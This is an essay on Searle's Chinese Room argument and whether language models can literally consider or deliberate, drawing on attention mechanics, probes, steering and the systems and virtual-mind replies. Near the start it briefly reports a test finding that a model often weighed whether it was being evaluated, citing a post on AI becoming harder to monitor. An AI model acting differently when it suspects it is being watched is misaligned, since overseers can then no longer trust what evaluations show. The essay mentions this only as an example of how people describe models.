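# Searle's Chinese Room and whether language models can be said to consider or deliberate

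## The question and the background it needs

The Chinese Room is a thought experiment that the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published in 1980 to argue that running a computer program is never enough for understanding. He was disputing the claim that programs of the 1970s literally understood the English sentences they responded to. The dispute now centres on language models, neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. People who use or study these models often write that a model "considered" a problem or "deliberated" before it answered. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such sentences are true, mistaken, or just a handy way to describe behaviour.

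Suppose a laboratory writes in a report that it tested all twelve of its samples, then several pages later that it never opened three of them. Someone asks a language model to summarize the report. The model writes, "These two statements conflict. Which is right?" The question is whether the model considered the contradiction.

People already describe language models as considering things. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, reports that in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, the model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The article summarises *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute.

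A speaker who means such a sentence as a literal attribution means that the system actually has the mental state. A speaker who means it as an as-if attribution means only that the system behaves as though it did, as a chess player might when she says the computer "wants" her queen. A count of the runs in which a model wrote about the possibility of a test would be enough to justify the as-if version of the 96% figure, but it would not settle whether the literal version is true.

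Critics of such language often call it anthropomorphism, a word that writers on AI use in two senses. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) use it to mean attributing human characteristics, such as understanding, to an AI system. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), uses it only for the error of reading human-like tendencies into a model's output too easily. The neutral sense is more useful because the other settles by definition whether the attribution is mistaken. Anyone who says that the model considered the contradiction is attributing a human-like property to something non-human, but this is a mistake only if the attribution is unwarranted. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined "anthropodenial" for the opposite mistake, refusing to recognise a capacity in an animal. Van Duijn and colleagues extend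 the term to people who dismiss a capacity in a model because the model does not achieve it in a recognisably human way.

### How a language model produces text

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with a number. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", which become 359, 71 and 66291 in an example from Keller and Eisenmann. A fragment such as "appiness" need not mean anything by itself. The scheme starts from single characters and keeps merging the pair that most often occurs side by side, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. This is a compromise between using whole words, which would require an impractically large vocabulary and still leave out rare words, and using single characters, which would make every text very long.

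The network then looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token and adds information about the token's position. These vectors pass through a series of layers, each of which revises them. The numbers the network computes along the way are called its activations.

Each layer has two main parts. The attention part brings information from earlier tokens into the vector of the current one, and a feed-forward part then transforms each vector separately. For example, the vector for "bat" may at first carry features of both the animal and the sports equipment. If "baseball" came earlier in the text, attention can bring in that information, and the animal features may drop out.

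To compute attention, the network derives three vectors from each token's vector: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update a token, it computes the score q·k/√d using that token's query with its own key and the key of every earlier token, where d is the number of entries in each key vector. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. Models that generate text give all later tokens a score of minus infinity, and hence a weight of zero, so the output doesn't depend on them. Each layer runs several of these computations, called "heads", in parallel, so one can track grammar while another links a pronoun to its noun.

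When a model reads the laboratory's report, attention allows the activations at "never opened three" to draw on those at "all twelve", several pages earlier. Only an experiment on a given model can settle whether it uses attention this way to register a conflict.

After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. After the words "these two statements", a model that has just processed the report might give "conflict" a high probability, "agree" a lower one and "banana" almost none. Software picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw according to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. Then the network runs again on the longer text, and the loop repeats until it produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole text is therefore a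 product of single steps:

P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

Here w₁ to wₖ are the tokens, and each factor is the probability of one token given all those before it.

Once the model has produced "these two statements conflict", those words become part of the input to every later step, alongside the laboratory's own sentences. The network could recompute anything else that passes between steps from the text. So there are two places to look for anything that could be called considering: the activations within a single step and the text that builds up over many steps.

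A language model is trained to predict the next token, but it could do this in many ways, so the task alone does not show that the model cannot consider anything. David Leslie, whom Keller and Eisenmann quote, takes the opposite view, arguing that language models join strings together by the probability of their co-occurrence and have no capacity for semantics. Keller and Eisenmann reply that a simple training objective does not imply simple processing. They compare training to evolution, which selects for little more than survival and reproduction and yet has produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. They are right that the objective permits more complex processing, since a network that registered the conflict between the two statements would predict the next token better than one that did not. But this gives no reason to think that any particular model does such processing.

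Knowing how a language model was designed does not settle whether it deliberates. Engineers know the hardware and the matrix multiplications completely, and they chose the training objective. But they lack an account of the procedure that turns input into output using billions of automatically tuned numbers, a gap researchers call the black-box problem.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in very large collections of text. They then fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good responses, and on the judgements of people who rate its outputs. They train a reasoning model further, so that it produces a long text, called its written reasoning or chain of thought, before it answers.

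That stage uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces an output, a reward function scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The method works because, as van Duijn and colleagues point out, it is usually easier to check whether an output is good than to write a good one. For instance, a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem without being able to solve it. Keller and Eisenmann put "reason" in quotation marks when they describe the purpose of the extra tokens, but they report that these tokens improve performance on tasks involving logic and relations between things.

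A reasoning model runs the same loop as any other language model, and each token of its written reasoning comes out of that loop and goes back into it. But its answer follows a long stretch of text that the model itself produced. Given the laboratory's report, a reasoning model might copy out both statements, note that twelve minus three is nine, write that nine tested samples cannot be twelve, and only then reply to the user. That looks much more like considering than the bare reply did. However, if the reward depends only on the final answer, training does not directly reward the written reasoning for accurately recording what led to that answer. Researchers use the word faithfulness for how accurately the reasoning records this.

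### Probes and steering

Since the text may not be a reliable record, researchers also study the model's activations. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence concerns what a model outputs, representational evidence concerns what information its activations contain, and mechanistic evidence concerns what changes when someone intervenes on them. Probes provide representational evidence, and steering provides mechanistic evidence.

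A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activations. Bürger and colleagues, whose method Keller and Eisenmann describe, had a model process true and false statements and collected the activations from its intermediate layers. They then trained a linear classifier to tell from those activations alone whether each statement was true. A linear probe computes w·h + b, where h is the vector of activations and researchers fit w and b to labelled examples. The sign of the result determines which label the probe predicts. Researchers then test the probe on statements they did not use to fit it.

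Neuroscientists use essentially the same technique on brain scans, but with much coarser data. One unit of a typical scan covers 27 cubic millimetres and averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. Researchers with access to a language model's network can record every activation.

To apply the method to the twelve samples, a researcher could collect many laboratory reports, half with a conflict between two statements and half without. She would record the activations at the end of the later statement, before the model had written anything, and train a probe to separate the two groups. If the probe also worked on new reports, information about the conflict would have been present in the model before it wrote "these two statements conflict".

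A probe with enough capacity may compute the information itself, in which case the researcher would be wrong to credit the model with it. This worry arose over a small network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers used nonlinear probes to recover the board position, so the probes might have been computing it instead of the network. Linear probes reduce this risk because they can compute so little. But even with a linear probe, the information it finds in the activations can be there without affecting what the model writes.

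Steering addresses that gap. Researchers choose a direction v in the space of activations, often one that a probe has found, and replace h with h + αv while the model is running, where α sets the strength and sign of the change. They then compare the output with the original. In the Othello work, the researchers altered the activations to represent a board with one piece flipped, and checked whether the network's next moves were legal on the altered board or on the real one. With the laboratory's report, researchers would subtract the direction for "conflict" and see whether the model still objected. A useful control is to add a random direction of the same size, since a large enough change in any direction will disrupt a model's output. If only the "conflict" direction removes the objection, and the rest of the summary stays the same, there is good reason to think that the information helped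 produce the objection.

### Understanding and considering

"Did the model consider the contradiction?" contains two questions that people often run together.

One question is whether the model understands the report in Searle's sense. Searle imagined a person who follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols and gives correct answers without understanding any Chinese. He concluded that a program cannot produce understanding merely by running. In later work he put this conclusion in terms of intentionality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains as the property of being about something. A desire for a piece of chocolate has this property, as do thoughts about Manhattan or Harry Potter. The term has no special connection to doing things on purpose. In the example, the question is whether anything in the model is about the three unopened samples,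 or whether the model contains only numbers that people outside it interpret as being about them.

The other question is whether any process in the model functions as "considering." Roughly, to consider a proposition is to have it active in a way that can affect what one goes on to conclude or do. To answer the question for a particular reply, we need to know whether the conflict between the statements registered anywhere in the model and whether that affected the reply.

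Someone could deny that a language model understands and still accept that it carries out the process of deliberation, because Searle's argument does not depend on which steps the program contains. The rule book in the room could include an instruction to compare any two figures for the same quantity and pass out a certain string of symbols if they differ. The person would then carry out a real comparison that determined the output, but he would still not know that the symbols had anything to do with samples.

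People can also understand something without considering it. A chemist who understands every word of the laboratory's report may miss the contradiction because she is tired or looking for something else. Understanding is a lasting capacity, whereas considering is an event that may not happen on a given occasion. Cognitive scientists make a related distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, its use on a particular occasion under particular constraints. So even if we proved that language models understand English, we still wouldn't know whether this model considered this contradiction. It might have produced "these two statements conflict" because such phrases often follow a request to review a document.

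Part of the confusion comes from the word "understand", which has weaker senses than Searle's. Keller and Eisenmann describe a framework by Chen and colleagues that separates ability-based accounts, on which a machine understands if it behaves well enough and passes tests, from model-based accounts, on which it also matters whether the machine has satisfactory internal representations of the world. A machine can therefore understand on an ability-based account but not on a model-based one. Searle's room is meant to pass any test of behaviour, so on an ability-based account it would understand Chinese, which Searle denies. Probes and steering bear directly on model-based accounts, but they are much less likely to persuade someone who accepts Searle's argument that formal operations do not amount to meaning, however they are organised.

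Whether a language model is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be one, is a separate question from the other two. Searle came to link consciousness closely with understanding, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that those who reject the link can hold that a program might create understanding without consciousness. They can also hold that a robot might be as conscious as a dog and understand no language.

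The questions overlap in what "considering" a contradiction requires. If it requires a state that is literally about the two statements, and Searle is right that no program can supply such a state by itself, then "the model considered the contradiction" is false, taken literally, of any system that merely runs a program. Results from probes and steering would not change that. If considering requires only that the conflict be active and affect the reply, experiments can show that the sentence is true. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that the philosophical dispute over whether language models understand is partly about words, and the same is true of this part of the dispute over considering, but whether the conflict registered in the model before it replied is an empirical question.

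## Searle's thought experiment and what it is meant to show

Searle argues that no program can supply such a state by itself, and he starts from a program that answered questions about restaurants. Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, and his colleagues built it in the 1970s and called it SAM (Script Applier Mechanism). A script, in their sense, describes what normally happens in a familiar situation. In the restaurant script, a customer goes in, sits down, gets a menu, orders, eats, pays and leaves.

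*What Makes SAM Run?* (Lehnert, 1975) includes a story that SAM processed. A hostess seats John and hands him a menu, a waiter comes to the table, and John orders lobster. The food comes quickly, and John leaves a large tip and goes. When asked what John ate, SAM printed "Lobster", and when asked who paid the bill, it printed "John". No sentence in the story mentions eating or paying.

SAM could do this because it matched each sentence to an event in the script and filled the gaps with the events that normally come in between. This produced a causal chain in which each state makes the next action possible and each action leads to the next state. To answer "What happened when the hostess gave John a menu?", the program returned the part of the chain from that event to the next one in the story: John read the menu, and the waiter saw him and came over. SAM also had a rule for working out the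 point of a question. The script specifies that the customer gets a menu but not who brings it, so when someone asked whether the waiter gave John a menu, SAM answered "No" and added that the hostess did.

Schank and Abelson wrote in *Plans* that if all stories were made of scripts, SAM could understand any story for which it had the knowledge. In 1978 Schank went further, writing that SAM "understands stories about domains about which it has knowledge" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

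In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used SAM to illustrate what he called strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and has other mental states. He took supporters of this view to claim that the machine literally understands the story, and that what the machine and its program do explains how people understand stories. He had no objection to what he called weak AI, which treats the computer only as a powerful tool for studying the mind, for instance by making psychological hypotheses precise enough to test.

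### The man in the room

Searle tests a theory of the mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked as the theory describes. So he imagines doing SAM's job himself, alone in a locked room. He knows no Chinese and is not even sure he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese writing or meaningless squiggles.

People outside the room give Searle a large batch of Chinese writing. They then give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which connect its symbols to the first two batches and tell him which symbols to hand back. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes, which is all he means by "formal". Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules the program.

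In time he becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers become so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker. The same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers as any English speaker would. One of Searle's stories is about a man who storms out of a restaurant after his hamburger arrives burnt. Asked whether the man ate it, Searle can answer "no" in both languages. He knows that the English question is about a hamburger, but he answers the Chinese one only by following rules about which shapes to hand back.

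The English questions work as a control. The person and the quality of the answers are the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference in understanding. Searle concludes that he understands the English stories but not the Chinese ones, and that SAM has nothing more than he has in the Chinese case.

The Stanford Encyclopedia summarises this narrow argument in two premises and a conclusion, roughly as follows:

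1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, strong AI is false.

The argument is valid, since one system that runs the program without understanding refutes a claim about every system. But the second premise has to hold for every possible program, or a supporter of strong AI could reply that Searle had picked the wrong one. Searle accepts this, writing that he can have "any formal program you like" and still understand nothing. His evidence is that this seems obvious to him when he imagines the case. Most of the replies accept that the man does not understand Chinese but deny that he is the right place to look for understanding.

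Searle is more cautious about the claim that the program explains human understanding. If he can run the program without understanding Chinese, running it is not sufficient for understanding. The program could still be part of what happens when he understands English. Searle admits that he has not ruled this out, and says only that nobody has given a reason to believe it.

### Brains, machines and causal powers

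Searle accepts that machines can think, because he holds that we are such machines. He thinks that an artificial machine could think too, if its builders duplicated whatever in the brain causes thought. He even accepts that a digital computer can think, if "digital computer" means anything that someone can correctly describe as running a program, because people fit that description. But he denies that anything could understand solely because it runs the right program. In 1984, he restated this conclusion as an argument from syntax to semantics.

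The argument therefore leaves open whether a computer running a language model understands anything, since its chips might have some physical property that produces understanding. That understanding would come from the chips rather than the model, so the same model running on different hardware might understand nothing.

Searle holds that the brain's particular biology gives it the causal power to produce intentionality, much as other biological processes produce milk and sugar. He argues that a program lacks such powers because it can run on almost anything. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had shown how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones, and Searle thinks it obvious that running SAM's program on one would not make the stones understand stories. He adds that a simulation of photosynthesis makes no sugar and a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody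 wet, and he sees no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) attributes to Searle the view that understanding requires the specific powers of biological neurons, citing his 1992 book. His 1980 claim was weaker. He wrote that Martians might have intentionality even though their brains were made of different stuff, and that whether other chemistry could produce it was an empirical question. But he never specified which properties of neurons matter, so nobody can check whether a chip has them. He also dismissed stones and water pipes as the wrong kind of stuff without investigating them empirically.

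A simulated rainstorm is not wet, but a simulated adding machine does add. The comparison with rainstorms cannot settle whether a simulation could understand, because it depends on the disputed assumption that understanding is more like rain than like adding. Searle says that his desk adding machine has "calculating capacities, but no intentionality", so he accepts that a machine can have a capacity without its states being about anything. Comparing two figures and producing an objection when they differ looks like a capacity of that kind.

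### Zero understanding, and doors that "know"

Critics told Searle that understanding comes in degrees and in different kinds, and that whether to apply the word is sometimes a matter of decision. He agreed but said this made no difference, because his argument needs only clear cases. He understands stories in English, understands French less well and German less well still, and understands no Chinese at all. His car and his adding machine understand nothing. He puts the programmed computer with them, saying that its understanding is "zero" rather than incomplete like his understanding of German.

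If Searle is right, a larger or better program may produce better answers, but it still contributes no understanding. His argument therefore rules out the compromise view that language models understand a little and larger ones understand more.

Searle then discusses how people talk about their tools. We say that a door "knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell", or that a thermostat perceives changes in the temperature. Searle accepts such sentences as long as nobody takes them literally. He thinks they come naturally because tools are extensions of our purposes, so we extend our own intentionality to them. A shop owner wants customers to be able to walk in, and "the door knows when to open" describes the door in terms of that aim. For Searle, these as-if attributions prove nothing about whether a door or a computer has intentionality. This is the earliest form, in the Chinese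 Room debate, of the charge that saying a machine understood or considered something is only a metaphor.

Searle wrote that if SAM understood stories only in the metaphorical sense in which a door understands instructions, the issue would not be worth discussing. But some supporters of strong AI meant literally that computers think. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, had claimed in 1963 that computers' cognition was exactly the same kind as people's. John McCarthy, another founder, wrote in 1979 that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle replied that if the "hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs, then so do telephones and light switches, and a science of the mind can no longer distinguish minds from everything else.

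Searle admits that he is asserting, without argument, that thermostats have no beliefs. He treats this as one of the facts the study of the mind starts from, and he holds that any theory that denies it is false. That won't persuade someone who thinks a thermostat has a very simple belief about the temperature.

The passage on doors shows that a sentence can sound natural without being literally true. If people find it easy to say that a model considered the contradiction between twelve tested samples and three unopened ones, that is no evidence that it did, but it is no evidence against it either, since we also find it easy to say such things of each other. Searle's explanation also fits language models less well than doors. An engineer installs a photoelectric cell so that the door will open when someone approaches. Nobody installs a part in a language model to detect conflicting statements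 in a laboratory report. If training has produced such a part, the developers' purposes do not explain why "the model noticed" seems the right description of what it does. The user's purposes still might, because she is using the model to check the report.

### A language model in the room

The idea of looking for thought inside a mechanism is much older than Searle's paper. Gottfried Leibniz, in his *Monadology*, imagined a thinking machine enlarged until a person could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing to explain a perception. In 1948 Alan Turing described a "paper machine", a program that a person carries out by following written instructions. His example played chess, and the person running it did not need to know the game. *The Game*, a Soviet short story (Dneprov, 1961), has 1,400 young mathematicians pass binary numbers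 to each other in a stadium. They learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese, which none of them speaks, into Russian. The professor in charge concludes that simulating thought is not thinking, but a delegate objects that nobody expects a single neuron to think either.

A person can run a language model in the same way. The 2022 blog post *Large Language Models and the Chinese Room* describes a version in which Searle has a notebook that assigns a number to every Chinese character and a large book with a grid of numbers on each page. He converts the message into numbers, multiplies them by the grid on the first page, multiplies the result by the grid on the second, and so on. After the last page, he turns the result back into characters and slips them under the door.

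weights.press' *The Chinese Room* gives full instructions for doing this with GPT-1, an early language model from OpenAI, whose 117 million numbers fill 80 printed volumes. The person does by hand what a computer would do, with a list of 768 numbers for each token, twelve layers, and a final score for each of the 40,478 tokens in the vocabulary.

A single token takes about 116 million multiplications. At one every five seconds, eight hours a day, the person would need about 55 years. (The instructions say 201 days, an arithmetical slip.)

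Current models are far larger. The numbers that training sets are called weights or parameters, and a model of moderate size has 70 billion of them. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which *LEAP-LLM* (2026) counts as two operations. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) uses the same rule, that the cost is about twice the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For one token, this gives

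2 × 70,000,000,000 = 140,000,000,000 operations.

A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so the man, working without sleep at one operation a second, would need about 4,400 years to produce one token.

That leaves out the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones. *LEAP-LLM* puts this at 4 × L × d operations for every earlier token, where L is the number of layers and d the length of the lists. With 80 layers and lists of 8,192 numbers, every thousand tokens of earlier text adds about 83 years to the work on each token. The man must also process the message before he can answer it, so if the laboratory's report were 2,000 tokens long, he would work for almost nine million years before writing the first word of "These two statements conflict."

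Some models use only part of their parameters for each token. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) gives the example of a Qwen model that activates 22 billion of its 235 billion, which would cut the time to about 1,400 years. Computers do the same work very quickly. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) cites about 150 tokens a second for Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on hardware available in 2024.

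The length of time does not affect the second premise, because after 4,400 years of arithmetic the man has produced one more token and still doesn't know what it means. But it makes the case much harder to imagine than Searle's description suggests, and some critics distrust intuitions about the case for that reason.

### Rules and learned weights

Searle wrote that "nothing that follows depends upon the details of Schank's programs". He said the same arguments applied to ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist, to SHRDLU, which followed typed commands about a world of toy blocks, and to any simulation of the mind that a computer could run. He reached the same conclusion about a program that simulated every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. A person could also carry out a language model's program by following instructions. If the man doesn't learn Chinese by matching shapes, he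 wouldn't learn it by doing the model's multiplications either. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) likewise treats explicit rules and learned weights as two forms of rule-based processing.

Searle's argument does not depend on the rulebook being a giant list of questions and answers, so a language model does not escape it by being unlike a list. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* correctly points out that no finite list would be enough. Someone outside the room could ask in Chinese for the product of any two numbers, so the book must contain a general method of multiplying. Searle's second premise covers general procedures as well, and SAM already used one to fill in events that a story left out.

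The 2022 blog post raises a different doubt. Its author had always thought that the room as a whole might understand, but was reluctant to say the same of language models because the numbers pass through the pages once, with no feedback. Searle would treat feedback as one more detail of the program. The objection also leaves out the feedback that does exist, since each character the man writes goes back into his input.

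So the narrow argument is as strong against a language model as it was against SAM. Replacing scripts with learned weights matters more for the claim that the program explains human understanding. The restaurant script was a hypothesis about how people follow stories, which anyone could read and dispute. Seventy billion unlabelled weights don't amount to a hypothesis, so running a language model does not by itself explain how people understand.

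Searle's account of where a computer's apparent meaning comes from also needs to change for language models. He held that whatever intentionality computers appear to have is in the minds of the people who program and use them. The people who wrote SAM's script knew what a bill was. Nobody wrote a language model's weights, so Searle would have to attribute its apparent intentionality to its users and the people who wrote its training text. He could accept this change without giving up either premise.

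Because the argument ignores the details of programs, it also reaches the same conclusion about every language model. Cybernetic Studio's *LLMs Unplugged*, a project at the Australian National University, prints simple language models as books that people run by hand. These are n-gram models, which choose the next word from counts of which words followed the last few in a collection of text. A model that looks back only two words cannot connect "never opened three" with "all twelve" several pages earlier, but a model with attention can, so it could detect the contradiction. Searle's argument implies that neither model understands anything, despite this difference.

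The man in the room could help find out whether the model deliberated. His sheets of paper hold the model's activations, so he could run a probe or steer the model with a little more arithmetic, though only a researcher outside the room would know what the results meant.

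## Replies about what in the room might understand

If the man in the room works through a language model's arithmetic and hands back the Chinese for "These two statements conflict", he does not know that he has commented on a laboratory report. Many of Searle's critics accept this but say it proves little, because something other than the man might understand the report.

### The systems reply

Searle calls the most direct version of this objection the systems reply. The man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the stock of Chinese symbols and his scratch paper. Supporters of the reply say the whole system understands the story, although the man does not.

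The philosopher Ned Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, separates the negative claim that Searle's inference is invalid from the positive claim that the system really does understand Chinese. The man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't imply that the system he belongs to is ignorant of it, just as Bill's company may have sold uranium to North Korea even if Bill never has. Block compares the man to a computer's central processor, which is one chip among many and doesn't need to think by itself for the computer to think.

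Searle offered the room as a counterexample to strong AI, so he has to show that nothing in it understands Chinese. A critic who claims only that he hasn't shown this doesn't need to prove that something in the room does understand. A critic who claims that something does needs separate evidence, and the uranium example provides none, since Bill's company may be innocent too. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, thought it contradictory to say that a machine speaks Chinese but doesn't understand it. His point would be evidence only if speaking well were enough for understanding, which Searle denies.

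Searle answers the systems reply by putting the whole system inside the man. The man memorises the rules and symbols, does all the calculations in his head and works outdoors. He can answer questions in Chinese, but he still doesn't know which symbol means "hamburger". Searle concludes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, the system can't either, because it "is just a part of him". Searle says he is embarrassed to give even this answer, because he finds it so implausible that the combination of a person who doesn't understand Chinese and bits of paper could understand it.

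Searle's original argument infers that the whole room doesn't understand Chinese because the man, who is part of it, doesn't. When he imagines the man memorising the rules, he instead infers that no part of the man understands Chinese because the man doesn't. Jack Copeland argues, in a paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, that this second inference is no safer than the first. Parts of our brains solve tensor equations so that we can catch a cricket ball, though few cricketers could solve one on paper. Something inside the man might likewise understand Chinese although he does not. Searle could reply that solving equations is mere calculation, which he accepts that adding machines can do, and that understanding is different. But he would then have to explain why a part of a person can calculate without the person's knowledge but cannot understand without it.

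Block argues that the Chinese-speaking system remains when the man memorises the paper. When the program requires him to copy a number from one sheet to another, he now copies it between remembered sheets. He still does the processor's work, and his memory replaces the other components. In Block's description, an English-speaking system implements a Chinese-speaking one but is not aware of its thoughts.

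Block makes the division between the man and the Chinese speaker clearer by turning the program into an office job, which the man does from nine to five. If someone speaks to him in English then, he asks them in Chinese to speak Chinese, or produces a badly pronounced "No speak English" that he may not recognise as English. At five he stops, and Chinese again means nothing to him. If the man decides to quit and become a magician, the Chinese speaker disappears, but if the Chinese speaker decides to become one, he has to wait until the man comes back to work. Block says that the man implements the Chinese speaker because the Chinese speaker depends on the man and not the other way round.

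Block compares the man and the Chinese system to a case of multiple personality, in which one personality is often unaware of another. The man's report that he notices no Chinese thoughts is therefore weak evidence that there are none. Block doubts that there is anything it is like to be the Chinese system. He notes that this doubt would help Searle if, as Searle later argued, a state can be about something only if it has the right connection to consciousness. But the thought experiment does not show that this connection is required, so Searle would need a separate argument.

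The philosopher John Haugeland objected, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, that the memorised room tests what it would be like to consciously carry out, in one's own mind, the operations that the theory says are enough for another mind. It no longer tests what it would be like if Searle's own mind worked as the theory describes. The theory does not predict that the person carrying out the operations would understand what the other mind understands, so Searle's ignorance of Chinese doesn't count against it.

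The blog post *Against John Searle, Gary Marcus, the Chinese Room thought experiment* applies this rejoinder to LaMDA, a language model that a Google engineer had described as sentient. The post imagines an operator who has memorised a vast arrangement of geometric shapes and moves them around in her mind by rules to work out what to say in Chinese. She does not know that the shapes and their relations match things in the world. The post concludes that she has split into two people, one of whom has no access to the meaning of what the other says. This explains how Chinese could be understood in her head without her knowledge, but the case does not require a second person, because a process could use a model of the world without being a person.

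Searle had anticipated the idea of two subsystems in one man. He writes that the English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants and that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He accuses his critics of begging the question, since their only reason to think the Chinese subsystem knows more is that it passes a test of behaviour, and he disputes the test. But "squiggle squiggle" is how the symbols look to the man, so Searle assumes what he set out to prove when he says that the subsystem knows nothing more. The accusation therefore applies to both sides, since neither has shown whether the subsystem understands.

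Searle also argues that the systems reply would give us too many minds. We can describe a stomach as processing information and running a program, so if a program with inputs and outputs is enough for understanding, stomachs understand. A supporter of the reply can answer that only some programs produce understanding and that a stomach doesn't run one of them. She then has to say which programs do. She can't just pick the ones that pass a conversation test if she agrees with Searle that such a test is inadequate.

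### Virtual minds

It is odd to say that a system made up of a man, a ledger and a pile of paper understands, so some critics prefer to say that running the program creates a new mind, distinct from both the man and the system. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky suggested this when Searle's paper first appeared, and philosophers now call it the virtual mind reply. The word "virtual" comes from computing, where one can describe a running machine at several levels: as binary code, as a program in a language such as LISP or, if the program is good enough, as a conversation in English.

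The philosopher David Cole developed the reply by considering what questions the room would have to answer. SAM answered questions about other people in restaurants, but a program that could pass for a Chinese speaker would also have to answer "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, the answers would not be Searle's, because his height, breakfast and opinions have no effect on what he hands back. Cole concludes that if running the program creates any understanding of Chinese, that understanding belongs to someone other than the man.

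Cole then supposes that one program answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese and Korean answers express different memories and beliefs, and each answerer denies knowing the other's language. A single mind cannot both know Korean and not know it, so if there are minds behind the answers, there must be two. They cannot both be the man, and nothing about him favours one over the other. Cole infers that a mind is more abstract than the physical system that produces it.

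Searle could accept all this and still deny that there are minds behind the answers. A games console can run one character who is clever and speaks Chinese and another who is stupid and speaks only English. Their traits don't belong to the console, but we don't usually conclude that the console has created two minds. We can use Cole's case to decide where to look for understanding, but not to establish that there is any.

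Hayes, Harnad and colleagues (1992) debated who bears the burden of proof in *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind*. Donald Perlis, a computer scientist, said he was rebutting a supposed proof that programs can't produce minds, not trying to prove that they can. He said the idea that they can may be implausible and still be true, and that Searle had only his opinion that the room contained no mind except his own. Perlis added that the theory itself predicts the man's ignorance, because someone who works at a lower level of a system does not see what happens at a higher one.

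Stevan Harnad, a psychologist, replied that Searle's argument gives good reason to reject a plausible-looking thesis by showing that it has an implausible consequence, though the argument was never a proof. Harnad admits that memorising the program could in principle give Searle a second mind. But he says it is also logically possible that a stone understands Chinese, and nobody takes that seriously. Real cases of multiple personality, he says, come from causes such as childhood abuse, not from learning a lot of rules. For Harnad, a "virtual mind" is only a set of symbols that we can interpret as if it had a mind, no more a mind than a simulated fire is a fire.

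Perlis is right that Searle has not excluded a second mind, but as Harnad says, that is no reason to believe in one. However, Harnad defends only the claim that running a program probably isn't enough for understanding, which is weaker than Searle's claim that it never is. The comparison with a stone is also weak, because a stone, unlike the room, gives no answers that need explaining.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose also appeals to plausibility. He imagines a room the size of India in which the country's people do the processing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he finds it very hard to believe that a disembodied understanding could accompany a person's calculations without affecting that person's consciousness. An earlier thought experiment of Cole's gives us reason to distrust the disbelief of whoever does the low-level work. Suppose that each of your neurons is conscious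 and knows what it is doing. The neurons would find it incredible that releasing chemicals adds up to someone who understands English, and they would be wrong. This doesn't show that Penrose's India understands anything, because we know from our own case that neurons can produce understanding, and we have no comparable knowledge of crowds.

Patrick Hayes, a computer scientist in the same symposium, thought that Searle's argument fails because the man isn't running the program at all. Instructions cause a computer's hardware to change state, whereas the man reads them and can get bored or take a break. If Hayes is right, we can't learn anything about computers from the man's failure to understand Chinese. Perlis answered that an operating system can also pause a program and resume it later. Block said that deciding to obey rules is one way of becoming a mechanism that follows them. The burden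 is on Hayes, since he wants to exclude a process that goes through all the right steps in the right order. He admitted that he did not yet have an exact definition of running a program that would exclude it.

### Who considered the contradiction?

Even if Cole's argument doesn't prove that a virtual mind exists, it separates the question of what ran a language model's computation from the question of who, if anyone, considered the contradiction.

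The data centre chips that ran the computation might also have been using the same weights to write a recipe for another user. The conflict between twelve tested samples and three unopened ones could have registered only in the activations of the run that processed the report, so it would be misleading to say that the chips or the weights considered it. "The model considered it" makes sense as shorthand for something that happened in one run. David Chalmers has discussed treating entities of this kind, each tied to a single conversation, as the ones we talk to.

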